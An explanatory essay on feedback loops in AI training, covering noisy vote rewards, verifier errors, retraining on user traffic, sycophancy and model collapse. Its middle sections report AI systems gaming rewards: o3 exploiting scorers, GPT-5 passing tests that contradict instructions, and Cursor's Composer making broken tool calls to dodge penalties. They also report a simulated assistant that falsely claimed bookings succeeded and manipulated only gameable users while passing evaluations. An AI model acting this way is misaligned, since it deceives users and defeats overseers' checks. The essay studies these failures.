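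Suppose every question pushes the weights one unit in the same useful direction, and each wrongly labelled question also pushes them five units in some other direction. If 20 of 100 questions have wrong labels and their errors point in random directions, the errors add up to about 5 × √20 = 22 units, compared with 100 useful units. With 10,000 questions and the same share of wrong labels, the errors add up to about 2 percent of the useful total. But if all the errors point the same way, they equal the useful total in both cases.

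More generally, the size of the misdirection relative to the correct update approaches

ε × (s_e/s_g) × √(ρ_e/ρ_g)

as the batch grows. Here ε is the share of questions with wrong labels, and s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of one question's error and of its correct contribution. ρ_e measures how far the errors of different questions point the same way, and ρ_g does the same for the correct contributions. If ρ_e is zero, the misdirection disappears in a large enough batch, however many labels are wrong.

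Wilson and colleagues tested this by scoring the same set of answers in different ways. In the table, a value of 1 means the labels would, on average, move the model in the same direction as true labels, and a negative value means they would move it away from that direction. The values are corrected for sampling noise, so they can be slightly above 1.

| Labels | Share of labels that are wrong | Agreement with the true direction |
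|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True labels, some flipped according to answer length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True labels, more flipped according to answer length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

Majority votes gave values within error of 1 on all five models tested. Rahman and colleagues found similar evidence when they replaced the true answers to some questions with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science when up to 70 percent of the labels were wrong, although other combinations of model and subject got worse at 50 percent. Qwen models are a lenient test, however, because they can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

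Rewards based on votes can move a model in the right direction at each step and still produce a worse model than rewards based on true answers. When Wilson and colleagues trained for 20 steps, vote-based rewards raised the accuracy of majority answers on held-out problems from 74.7 to 77.2 percent, while rewards based on true answers raised it to 84.5 percent. In a shorter comparison, doubling the batch size did not close the gap. Errors from successive steps also added up slightly faster than random errors would.

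These results are compatible with the collapses. A habit of answering 0 raises agreement on every question, so its errors all point the same way and larger batches cannot average them out. The runs by Wilson and colleagues may also have been too short for a collapse to occur. They covered about 5,000 questions in 20 large steps, while the accuracy of the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained on DAPO peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 questions. The models and step sizes differ, so the comparison is rough.

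The two papers disagree about how well it works to take votes only once, from the original model. Wilson and colleagues found that these fixed labels were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced much less of the useful update. Shafayat and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar accuracy over a whole run, and that fixed labels gave more stability. For a long run without any true answers, I would use fixed labels, because fresh votes can fail completely and the failure can't be detected from the vote reward.

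### Wrong answers that pass the check

A verifier can also reward the wrong thing. Suppose a model is learning to write a difficult program and is rewarded when its code passes a set of unit tests. Out of 1,000 attempts, 10 are correct and 50 are faulty but pass anyway, perhaps because they return the expected outputs for the tested inputs and do nothing useful otherwise. Early training then rewards faulty programs five times as often as correct ones.

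The imbalance can grow. The table uses the same simplified policy that earlier showed a common method crowding out a rarer one.

| Stage of training | True solutions | Faulty programs that pass | Programs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| Middle | 3% | 72% | 25% |
| Late | 0.6% | 98% | 1% |

The pass rate rises from 6 to 99 percent, while true solutions end up rarer than at the start.

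These tests reject about 95 percent of wrong programs. On an easier task that the model solves half the time, tests with the same rejection rate would pass one faulty program for every 20 correct ones, so training would mostly reward correct programs. A verifier that works well early on can therefore fail when training moves to harder tasks. On the hard task, adding tests that catch nine in ten of the faulty programs that still pass would leave two correct programs for every faulty one.

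Verifier errors are also unlikely to cancel out in the way that wrong votes can. A trick such as recognising the test inputs may work on many programming tasks, so the errors it produces would all reward the same behaviour.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models cheat on coding tests. It changes the unit tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks in one version. The pass rate varied greatly with the wording of the instructions, so this figure does not show how often the model cheats in ordinary use.

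METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had exploited the scoring in about 30 percent of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1 percent on a larger set, mostly of software tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that the model could often see the scoring code in the research tasks. Newer models, whose rates may be higher or lower, have since replaced both GPT-5 and o3. In August 2026, METR reported that agents in a cyber evaluation had sought information about how its scorer worked.

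### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

A system trained with a perfect verifier can still have a serious weakness if training rarely produces the situation that would expose it. KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly through self-play, is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

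The adversarial program beats KataGo mainly by luring it into building a ring of stones around a small group, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. The adversarial program isn't better at Go in general, and amateurs can beat it. A strong amateur learned its method and used it to beat top Go programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's training games were all scored correctly under the rules. But a program that plays against itself meets only its own strategies, and KataGo seldom produced games in which an opponent exploited this mistake. This gap in the training data resembles a district that officers never visit, except that an opponent can deliberately look for the gap.

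*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. One added hand-built positions that showed the weakness, another alternated between training attackers and training the program against them, and the third changed the type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. If robustness is this hard to achieve in a game with exact rules and unlimited practice, it will probably be harder for coding agents, whose opponents and tests are much more varied.

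### What filtered data converge to

Developers also use verifiers to filter synthetic data. A model writes examples, the verifier discards those it judges to be wrong, and the next model trains on the rest. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a linear regression model, this filtering can improve the estimate at first because the verifier adds information that the model lacked. As the process repeats, however, the estimate converges to the verifier's own best estimate, which the researchers call its "knowledge center".

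Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and the model's estimate starts at 8. Each round, the verifier discards the examples it scores as least plausible, which moves the model's estimate 30 percent of the remaining distance toward 11.

| Round | Model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.0 | Less than 0.1 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
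| 10 | 10.9 | 0.9 |

The model is almost exactly right after three rounds, then gets worse as it moves toward the verifier's mistake. If it had started at 14, it would have improved throughout, but its error would never have fallen below 1. A developer who judged progress by the share of examples the verifier accepted would have no reason to stop at round three, because that share would keep rising.

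Yi and colleagues also tested the idea on a small generator of handwritten digits, and the results agreed with the theory. They did not prove the result for large language models, but it suggests what to expect from different filters. A sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so repeated filtering does not push a model toward invalid ones. If the filter is another language model that gives higher scores to long, confident answers, each round of training is likely to make the new model's answers longer and more confident, even where short answers would be more accurate.

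## Assistants retrained on their own users' traffic

Once an assistant is in use, its users can do some of the filtering that a verifier does during training. They keep some answers, complain about others and occasionally rate one. A developer that trains the next version on this deployment traffic gets a huge number of checks at little cost, but they cover only the answers that a released model gave.

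### Which conversations developers keep

OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026). The training setting is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts. *What if I want to keep my history on* explains that it is off for the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans and for the API. OpenAI also does not train on temporary chats.

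Anthropic used to train on consumer conversations only if people opted in. In September 2025 it began to include everyone who does not opt out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Under Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*, the company keeps users' data for five years if they allow training and for 30 days if they don't, and it does not train on conversations that users delete. Wheeler notes that even after someone opts out, Anthropic may process conversations that they report through its feedback tools.

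These rules shape the data before anyone rates an answer. By default, the training data for the next ChatGPT includes conversations from a student on a free plan but not from a law firm on an Enterprise plan. When users delete a conversation with Claude because it went badly, they also remove evidence of the failure.

### How Cursor turns a keystroke into a reward

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has described the rest of the path in unusual detail. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for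 showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent. The method needs on-policy data, so Cursor releases each new version to users and collects their responses for the next update, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If users typed as much as before, they accepted roughly the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main gain was fewer interruptions.

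The model receives a reward of zero when it shows nothing, whether or not the programmer would have welcomed a suggestion. If it underrates some kind of suggestion and stops showing it, programmers can't accept it, just as applicants can't repay a loan that a bank refused them.

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it, all in about five hours. In a trial with users, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

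Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. The agent learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since this avoided the penalty that a valid attempt usually brought. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The agent also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less and changed the reward. Both are cases of selective observation, but here the learner controlled which of its failures went unrecorded.

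Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in live use, because real users have work to finish and will object. That is plausible when an agent stops writing code, but less so when users can't see the fault, as with the shopping adviser that made up 8K televisions.

### What live use adds

Developers put up with these problems partly because real users bring tasks that nobody would think to write for a test set. Jackson and colleagues point out that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Live use also produces some real outcomes, such as whether an edit is still in the code later.

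A purchase is another such outcome. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes an agent that learns to give a higher rank to the item a customer bought. Customers mostly choose among the products an agent shows them, so purchases have the same problem as clicks on a ranked list. Customers also buy before trying the product, so a purchase has the same weakness as an immediate rating.

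Users' next messages can be more informative than a rating, because they often explain what went wrong. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use them without any separate reward model. After a user replies, they show the model that reply and recompute how likely each token of its original answer would have been. A token's advantage is

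log(probability given the user's reply / original probability).

In their example, a user asks for only YES or NO, the model adds a sentence of explanation, and the user complains. If including the complaint in the model's context lowers the probability of a word in that sentence from 50 percent to 5 percent, the word's advantage is about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely.

In one experiment, researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations. An 8-billion-parameter model improved on all five benchmark measures, including a rise from 49.3 to 51.9 percent on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of another model. A 4-billion-parameter model gained more on that test but got slightly worse on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The experiment shows that users' follow-up messages contain useful information, but it does not test what happens when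 a model trains repeatedly on replies to its own answers, because the logged answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The researchers started with about 20,000 conversations and had to drop some 6,000 because the user never replied. Presumably some of those users got what they needed and others gave up. It is just as hard to interpret a user who continues without correcting the assistant. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) treats this as a good sign, but people also continue when they haven't noticed a mistake.

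### One heart per thousand messages

Meta tested a much sparser signal. Users of its assistant can press and hold a message to mark it with a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts and used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the assistant in live use, with at least a million prompts for each.

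| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million messages | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | About 1,100 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart when they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the model learned to say goodbye. In one example, it answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

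Hearts are common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. After training, they increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Someone fixing a spreadsheet rarely sends a heart, so the developer learns little from this reward about whether the assistant helped.

Before the experiment, the reward model had passed a demanding check. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. It also correctly predicted that the new versions would get more hearts. But giving hearts more weight lowered the helpfulness score, so a model that predicts hearts well does not necessarily measure helpfulness well. Han and colleagues recommend using the heart score only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

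### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, attributed this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on May 2.

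According to the second account, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how small changes can add up in this way. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and a flattering one scores 0.8, while users' ratings average 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. The honest answer has the higher total as long as ratings get less than a third of the weight. If one change moved a fifth of the total weight to users' ratings, the honest answer would still score higher, but a second change of the same size would put the flattering answer ahead.

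OpenAI's offline tests of the model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured the same approval that training had just rewarded. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' impressions.

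OpenAI watched the full release for two days and concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that Sunday night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since promised that behaviour problems can block a release even when user trials look good.

The role of the thumbs ratings is uncertain, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and neither account compares versions trained with and without the ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky. OpenAI withdrew the model before training a successor on users' reactions to it, so the episode is not an example of runaway feedback.

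### Manipulating only the users who reward it

Several months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had simulated a more extreme case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small Llama model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, another language model supplied positive or negative ratings, and the researchers trained the Llama model on the results.

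In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when told about the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users asked about harmful plans such as taking drugs, and the assistant learned to encourage those plans.

The researchers then made only 2 percent of users in the second task "gameable", meaning that they rewarded harmful encouragement. The rest preferred sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice would please 98 users in 100, but the conversations contained hints about each user's character, so an assistant could please all 100 by giving harmful encouragement only to the gameable ones. Training produced an assistant that did this. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would find about two bad ones, and the trained assistant scored no differently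 from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

The remedies had mixed results. Raising the share of safety data in the training mix to as much as 75 percent improved scores on safety benchmarks but reduced harmful behaviour only a little. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

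All of these users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. In the 2 percent case, the background text described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, although the result held with other cues. Real users may give weaker cues. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others, from about the same time, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions.

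Later work covers parts of the problem. Meta's experiment used real users and found gushing replies and needless goodbyes, but it reported averages, which could easily hide harm to 2 percent of people. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies misalignment that emerges when models compete for the approval of simulated audiences. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines how users could manipulate a model just by rating its answers, inserting false knowledge that then reaches everyone else.

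### When a model's old answers come back as labels

Ratings are at least the user's own reaction, but other parts of the traffic may be the model's own output. For example, when a programmer accepts a suggestion, it becomes part of a file that looks like the programmer's work. Paid workers can cause the same problem. In one study, 33 to 46 percent of crowd workers asked to write a summary pasted in a language model's output instead, according to *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues, 2025).

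They study how much harder learning becomes when a learner can't tell new information from a repeat. In each round, the learner commits to a rule and then sees an example with a label. The label is either true or what one of the learner's earlier rules would have predicted. Only disagreements with true labels count as mistakes.

In the earlier example of an electronic part with 1,000 possible temperature limits, a learner that halves the range each time makes at most about ten mistakes if every label is true. If an adversary can mix in repeats, it can force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to the number of possible limits.

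Halving the range fails because it can leave the learner with labels it cannot trust. Suppose the learner's first rule is that parts fail from 500 degrees upward, and it then sees a part survive at 700. That label contradicts the only rule the learner has had, so it must be true, and the learner moves its limit to 850. For a part at 800 degrees, the first rule predicts failure and the second predicts survival, and either could still be right. Any label the learner sees for 800 degrees might repeat one of these predictions, so none can settle the question. Dmitriev and colleagues call this a trap region, and prove that a learner with one can go on making mistakes at a steady rate forever.

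A cautious learner avoids the trap by starting with the prediction that no part ever fails and lowering its temperature limit only when it sees a failure where it predicted survival. All its earlier rules predicted survival there too, so the failure cannot be a repeat of an earlier prediction. But the learner may have to lower the limit one degree at a time. If the temperatures arrive at random, its expected number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

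Real traffic is not an adversary, and the researchers list more realistic versions as open problems, including one in which a known share of the labels is true. But the trap is relevant to a model that its developer replaces every few hours, because its many past versions will have disagreed about a lot. Unlike the learner in the theorem, a developer can record what the model wrote. Once the repeated labels are identified, the learner can ignore them, and the problem becomes an ordinary one again. Such records help little once users rewrite an answer in their own words or come to believe it.

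### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that retraining assistants on their own users' traffic could eventually make whole populations settle on false beliefs. An assistant learns what its users think and repeats it to them. They take this as independent confirmation and become more confident, and the assistant then learns from their greater confidence.

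In their mathematical model, one assistant and N − 1 users estimate an unknown quantity. Users make their own noisy measurements and also listen to the assistant, which knows only what users believe. The assistant gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and users give the assistant's a weight of λ₂, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own belief. The group never settles on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

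The left side is the factor that multiplies a belief's weight each time the belief passes from the users to the assistant and back. If it is 1.1, the belief has about 117 times its original weight after 50 passes, and its weight grows faster than new measurements can offset. If it is 0.9, about half a percent of the weight is left, and the measurements determine the outcome.

With 100 users, both weights need only be above 0.1, which Qiu and colleagues consider a weak condition. But how easily the condition is met depends heavily on how the assistant combines its users' views. If it treats them all as one source, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), and lock-in occurs only if people trust the assistant more than themselves. The researchers also note that people tend to trust each member of a large group less, and that fact-checking and other outside evidence work against lock-in.

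In an illustrative simulation, 100 simulated people repeatedly consulted an assistant about four contested topics, such as population decline. Their views converged near one end of the scale on every topic. However, the people were all played by language models, which were told how far to trust the assistant and received no new evidence from other sources.

The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations between 167,062 people and GPT models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then looked for sudden changes in trend when the site switched to a new version of a model, because most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned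 downward after all three switches they could test. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed toward less variety, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main measure was not among them.

Three switches is a small sample, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know why variety fell. A new version may attract different tasks, or people may learn what it is good at and ask for more of that. Less varied messages also don't show that anyone's beliefs changed, let alone that they became false. Qiu and colleagues call for randomised experiments, which AI companies could run on their own users. Outsiders could try smaller experiments with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for only some participants.

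## AI-written text in the web data that developers share

People publish much of what assistants write for them in blog posts, product descriptions and company websites. When developers crawl the web for pretraining text, they collect this text along with the output of other companies' models. Cursor can tell which edits its own model suggested, but a developer that trains on a crawl usually has to guess who wrote a page.

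### How much of the web AI has written

Recent estimates of how much web text is AI-written range from 10 to 50 percent. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran an AI detector on 10,000 English-language pages that Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive, collected in July 2026. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, studied 55,400 articles in Common Crawl. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study, with 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls.

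| Study | What it counts | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles that are mostly AI-written | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language, corrected for detector errors | August 2026 | 24% |

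Much of the range comes from differences in what each study counts. A crawl includes many pages older than ChatGPT. If 30 percent of its pages are newer and 35 percent of those contain AI text, then about 10 percent of the whole crawl does. But the 35 percent may not hold for all new pages. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date, and those are not a random subset.

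Graphite counts only articles and listicles of at least 100 words, which companies can publish in bulk to attract search traffic. It found that the AI share of new articles had stayed near 50 percent since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that growth in the AI share had sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since. Both findings can be right, because even if half of new articles are AI-written every year, the AI share of the whole archive keeps rising as new pages join old ones. The faster growth may come from pages that Graphite leaves out. About four-fifths of the increase since 2021 was on poorly connected domains, such as those of small businesses, local organisations and private individuals.

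### What detector errors do to the estimates

A detector misses some AI text and flags some human text. If it catches a share s of AI pages and wrongly flags a share f of human pages, then

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f).

Visokay and colleagues estimated the false positive rate, f, from crawls made before 2022, when hardly anyone published AI text. Their main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from that period and 28.5 percent of pages that combined English with another language. On test sets it had not trained on, it detected about 72 percent of fully AI-written English texts, but only 36 percent of those in other languages.

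If this detector flagged 27 percent of English-only pages, the true share containing AI text would therefore be about 33 percent, but if it flagged 28.5 percent of bilingual pages, the true share would be zero. Visokay and colleagues add a second detector for pages with English text and let the error rates vary with language, page length and type of site. They estimate that 33 percent of English-only pages contained AI text in August 2026.

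That is more than three times Pew's figure, although both teams ran Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages, a month apart. Pew did not correct for errors, but that alone does not explain the whole difference. Pew's version flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT. Even if that version missed as much AI text as in the tests, the true share would be only about 13 percent.

The teams also set different thresholds and prepared the pages differently. Visokay and colleagues extracted each page's main text and dropped pages where it was shorter than 500 characters. These pages and failed captures made up 42 percent of the archive. Pew used the whole body text, including menus and footers, which could make the detector miss an AI-written passage. These differences might explain the rest of the gap, but nobody has run both methods on the same pages.

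Graphite reports much smaller errors, with each of its three detectors missing less than 2 percent of AI articles on average. But its test articles came straight from three recent models, and it did not test drafts that a person had later rewritten.

None of these studies measures the share of AI text in a training set, because developers choose which pages to keep. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 12 percent of pages in the best-connected domains and about 6 percent of .edu and .gov pages, but nearly 30 percent of .com pages. A developer that favours universities and well-known institutions will therefore train on less AI text than the crawl average suggests.

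Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written websites were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than other websites, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. They found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a month's sample and its rate of false statements, but with only about three years of monthly data, they could easily have missed a small effect.

### How rare text disappears

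Greater similarity matters because model collapse begins with the loss of rare content. Suppose a phrase appears in one text in 1,000, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 texts for its successor. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. If none does, a successor trained only on those texts has no example from which to learn the phrase.

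If the phrase is still present after one round, the chance of losing it in the next round is the same. The table shows the approximate chance that a phrase has disappeared when each model trains only on 1,000 texts generated by the previous model.

| Original frequency | Gone after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 97% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
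| 1 in 100 | Almost never | 4% | 18% |

On average, chance leaves a phrase's frequency unchanged, whether the phrase is common or rare. Only 16 percent of phrases that start at one in 1,000 survive ten rounds, but those that do are about six times as common as they were at the start. A rare mistake can spread in the same way, so the last model may repeat some errors with high confidence and lack information about other things.

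The way people use models adds a bias toward common text. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, point out that low-temperature settings, which make a model choose likely words more often, remove rare content from its output. At a temperature of 0.5, a model squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If one wording has a probability of 90 percent and another 10 percent, the rarer one appears in 1.2 percent of the output. If a new model learns from that output and generates text at the same temperature, the share falls to about 0.015 percent, even with unlimited samples.

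An earlier study, *Data Feedback Loops*, examined a system in which a model's recorded interactions become later training data. It linked the growth of bias to the same property, finding that models were more stable when their outputs resembled random samples from their training data. For example, if women appeared in two-thirds of a captioning model's kitchen training photos, the model could roughly preserve that proportion by labeling unclear figures as women two-thirds of the time. If it always picked the likelier label, the next dataset would be more skewed.

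### The dispute over model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known in 2024. They demonstrated it in simple statistical models, image generators and language models that trained repeatedly on earlier output, according to *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025). Their language models began to repeat phrases within ten rounds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that year that developers rarely throw away their old data. When they added each round's synthetic data to the earlier data, including the original real data, collapse did not occur.

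Suppose each model estimates an average from samples its predecessor generated, and one round of sampling adds a squared error of 1. If each round replaces the data, the errors add up, and the expected squared error after 100 rounds is 100. If the developer keeps all the data, the second batch makes up half of the pool, so it adds a squared error of 1/4. The third adds 1/9, and the total never exceeds about 1.64, however many rounds follow. The patrol urn with equal crime rates settled for the same reason, since each new ball mattered less than the one before.

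Later results differ. According to Wang and colleagues, Bertrand and colleagues found that training stays stable if the ratio of synthetic to real data is below a threshold, while Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a very small amount of synthetic data can cause collapse. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. An error that levels off at 1.64 could count as collapse if the term covers any lasting loss compared with training on real data, but not if it means that each model is worse than the last.

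The speed of collapse is also uncertain. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced the rapid loss of variety in their own experiments to a software setting. They had a small model continue 4,200 prompts, kept 2,100 of the texts, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated the process.

Their software picks each token by giving every candidate a random number and choosing the one with the highest ratio of probability to number. The random numbers depend on a seed, so if all the texts in a batch share a seed, they get the same numbers at the same position. A token with a probability of 10 percent that is given the number 0.01 will then be chosen about 91 percent of the time, in text after text. Training on those texts makes the token more likely, and if the next round uses the same seed, the token gets the same low number again.

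| Texts in a round share a seed | Seeds repeat every round | Unique four-word sequences after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15.2% |
| Yes | No | 95.5% |
| No | Yes | 99.8% |
| No | No | 99.9% |

Seven models from five families lost variety quickly with a repeated, shared seed and kept it with separate seeds. Even with separate seeds, five of the eight models that Liu and Han tested drifted slowly, and the other three became incoherent within three rounds, although their text still contained few repeated phrases. Liu and Han also found signs of a shared seed in the data from one peer-reviewed study of model collapse. It is unknown how many other experiments a shared seed affected. Their findings weaken the case that training on synthetic text destroys variety within a few rounds, but are consistent with slower losses like those in the phrase example.

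### How much real text is enough

Hardt applies his stable-signal theory to this problem, treating real text as the signal and the model's own output as the feedback. If each round uses a fresh training set with 10 percent real text and 90 percent text from the latest model, the error in the model's next-token probabilities shrinks by a tenth per round.

If the developer instead keeps all the old data and adds the same mixture to it, the remaining error after t rounds is roughly proportional to

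t^(−r/(r + g)),

where r and g are the amounts of real and generated text that each round adds. With 10 percent real text, the exponent is −0.1. The table assumes that the starting pool is as large as one round's additions.

| Rounds | Error left with fresh training sets | Error left when the developer keeps all data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 81% |
| 100 | Less than 0.01% | 66% |
| 1,000 | Almost none | 52% |

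Halving the error again in the growing pool would take about a million rounds, because each new batch of real text makes up a smaller share of the pool, which still contains all the earlier models' errors.

This is compatible with the result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who start with real data and ask whether errors build up, whereas Hardt asks how long a model takes to recover from a bad start. Keeping old data slows both the build-up of errors and the recovery, so it protects a developer well if the first dataset was clean but is a poor remedy if it was not.

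Xie and Hu describe collapse as nearly impossible to reverse, but in Hardt's theory it is reversible as long as enough real text keeps arriving. The share of real text in each new training set can fall over time, but not too quickly. For example, if it starts at 10 percent and halves every round, about 81 percent of the original error never goes away.

These results ignore sampling error. In Hardt's equations, a model that trains only on its own output never changes, but in the earlier example, it can lose a rare phrase in a single round. Real text can bring the phrase back. If 100 of the 1,000 texts in each round are real, a lost phrase that occurs in one of every 1,000 real texts has about a 10 percent chance of reappearing in them each round.

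The equations also assume the same share of real text for every context. On the web, that share varies by subject, language and type of site. If people stop writing about a subject themselves, models get no new real text to correct their errors about it, even if the web as a whole still contains plenty.

### A mixture that nobody controls

In Hardt's model, one developer trains on its own output and fresh real text. On the web, the mix of AI-written and real text depends on what millions of people publish, and each developer's model picks up mistakes from competitors' models as well as from its own output.

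Suppose ten assistants each write a tenth of the AI text online, and all make the same mistake equally often. If one developer fixes its assistant, the next crawl still contains 90 percent of the mistakes, so that developer must keep filtering out those made by the other nine assistants. Most of the benefit from its cleaner output goes to its competitors. Text that people wrote independently of models is therefore a common resource. Any publisher can save money by replacing it with unlabelled AI text, which leaves every developer with less of it to train on. Dan Klein, a professor at Berkeley, asked in the Axios article *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* what would fuel the models if people stopped creating knowledge without them.

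Having several developers could also help, because unrelated errors in their models' text would partly cancel out, as wrong majority votes can. But Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written websites resemble one another, which suggests that several models share at least some tendencies. They note that it is an open question whether collapse proceeds differently when many different models contribute.

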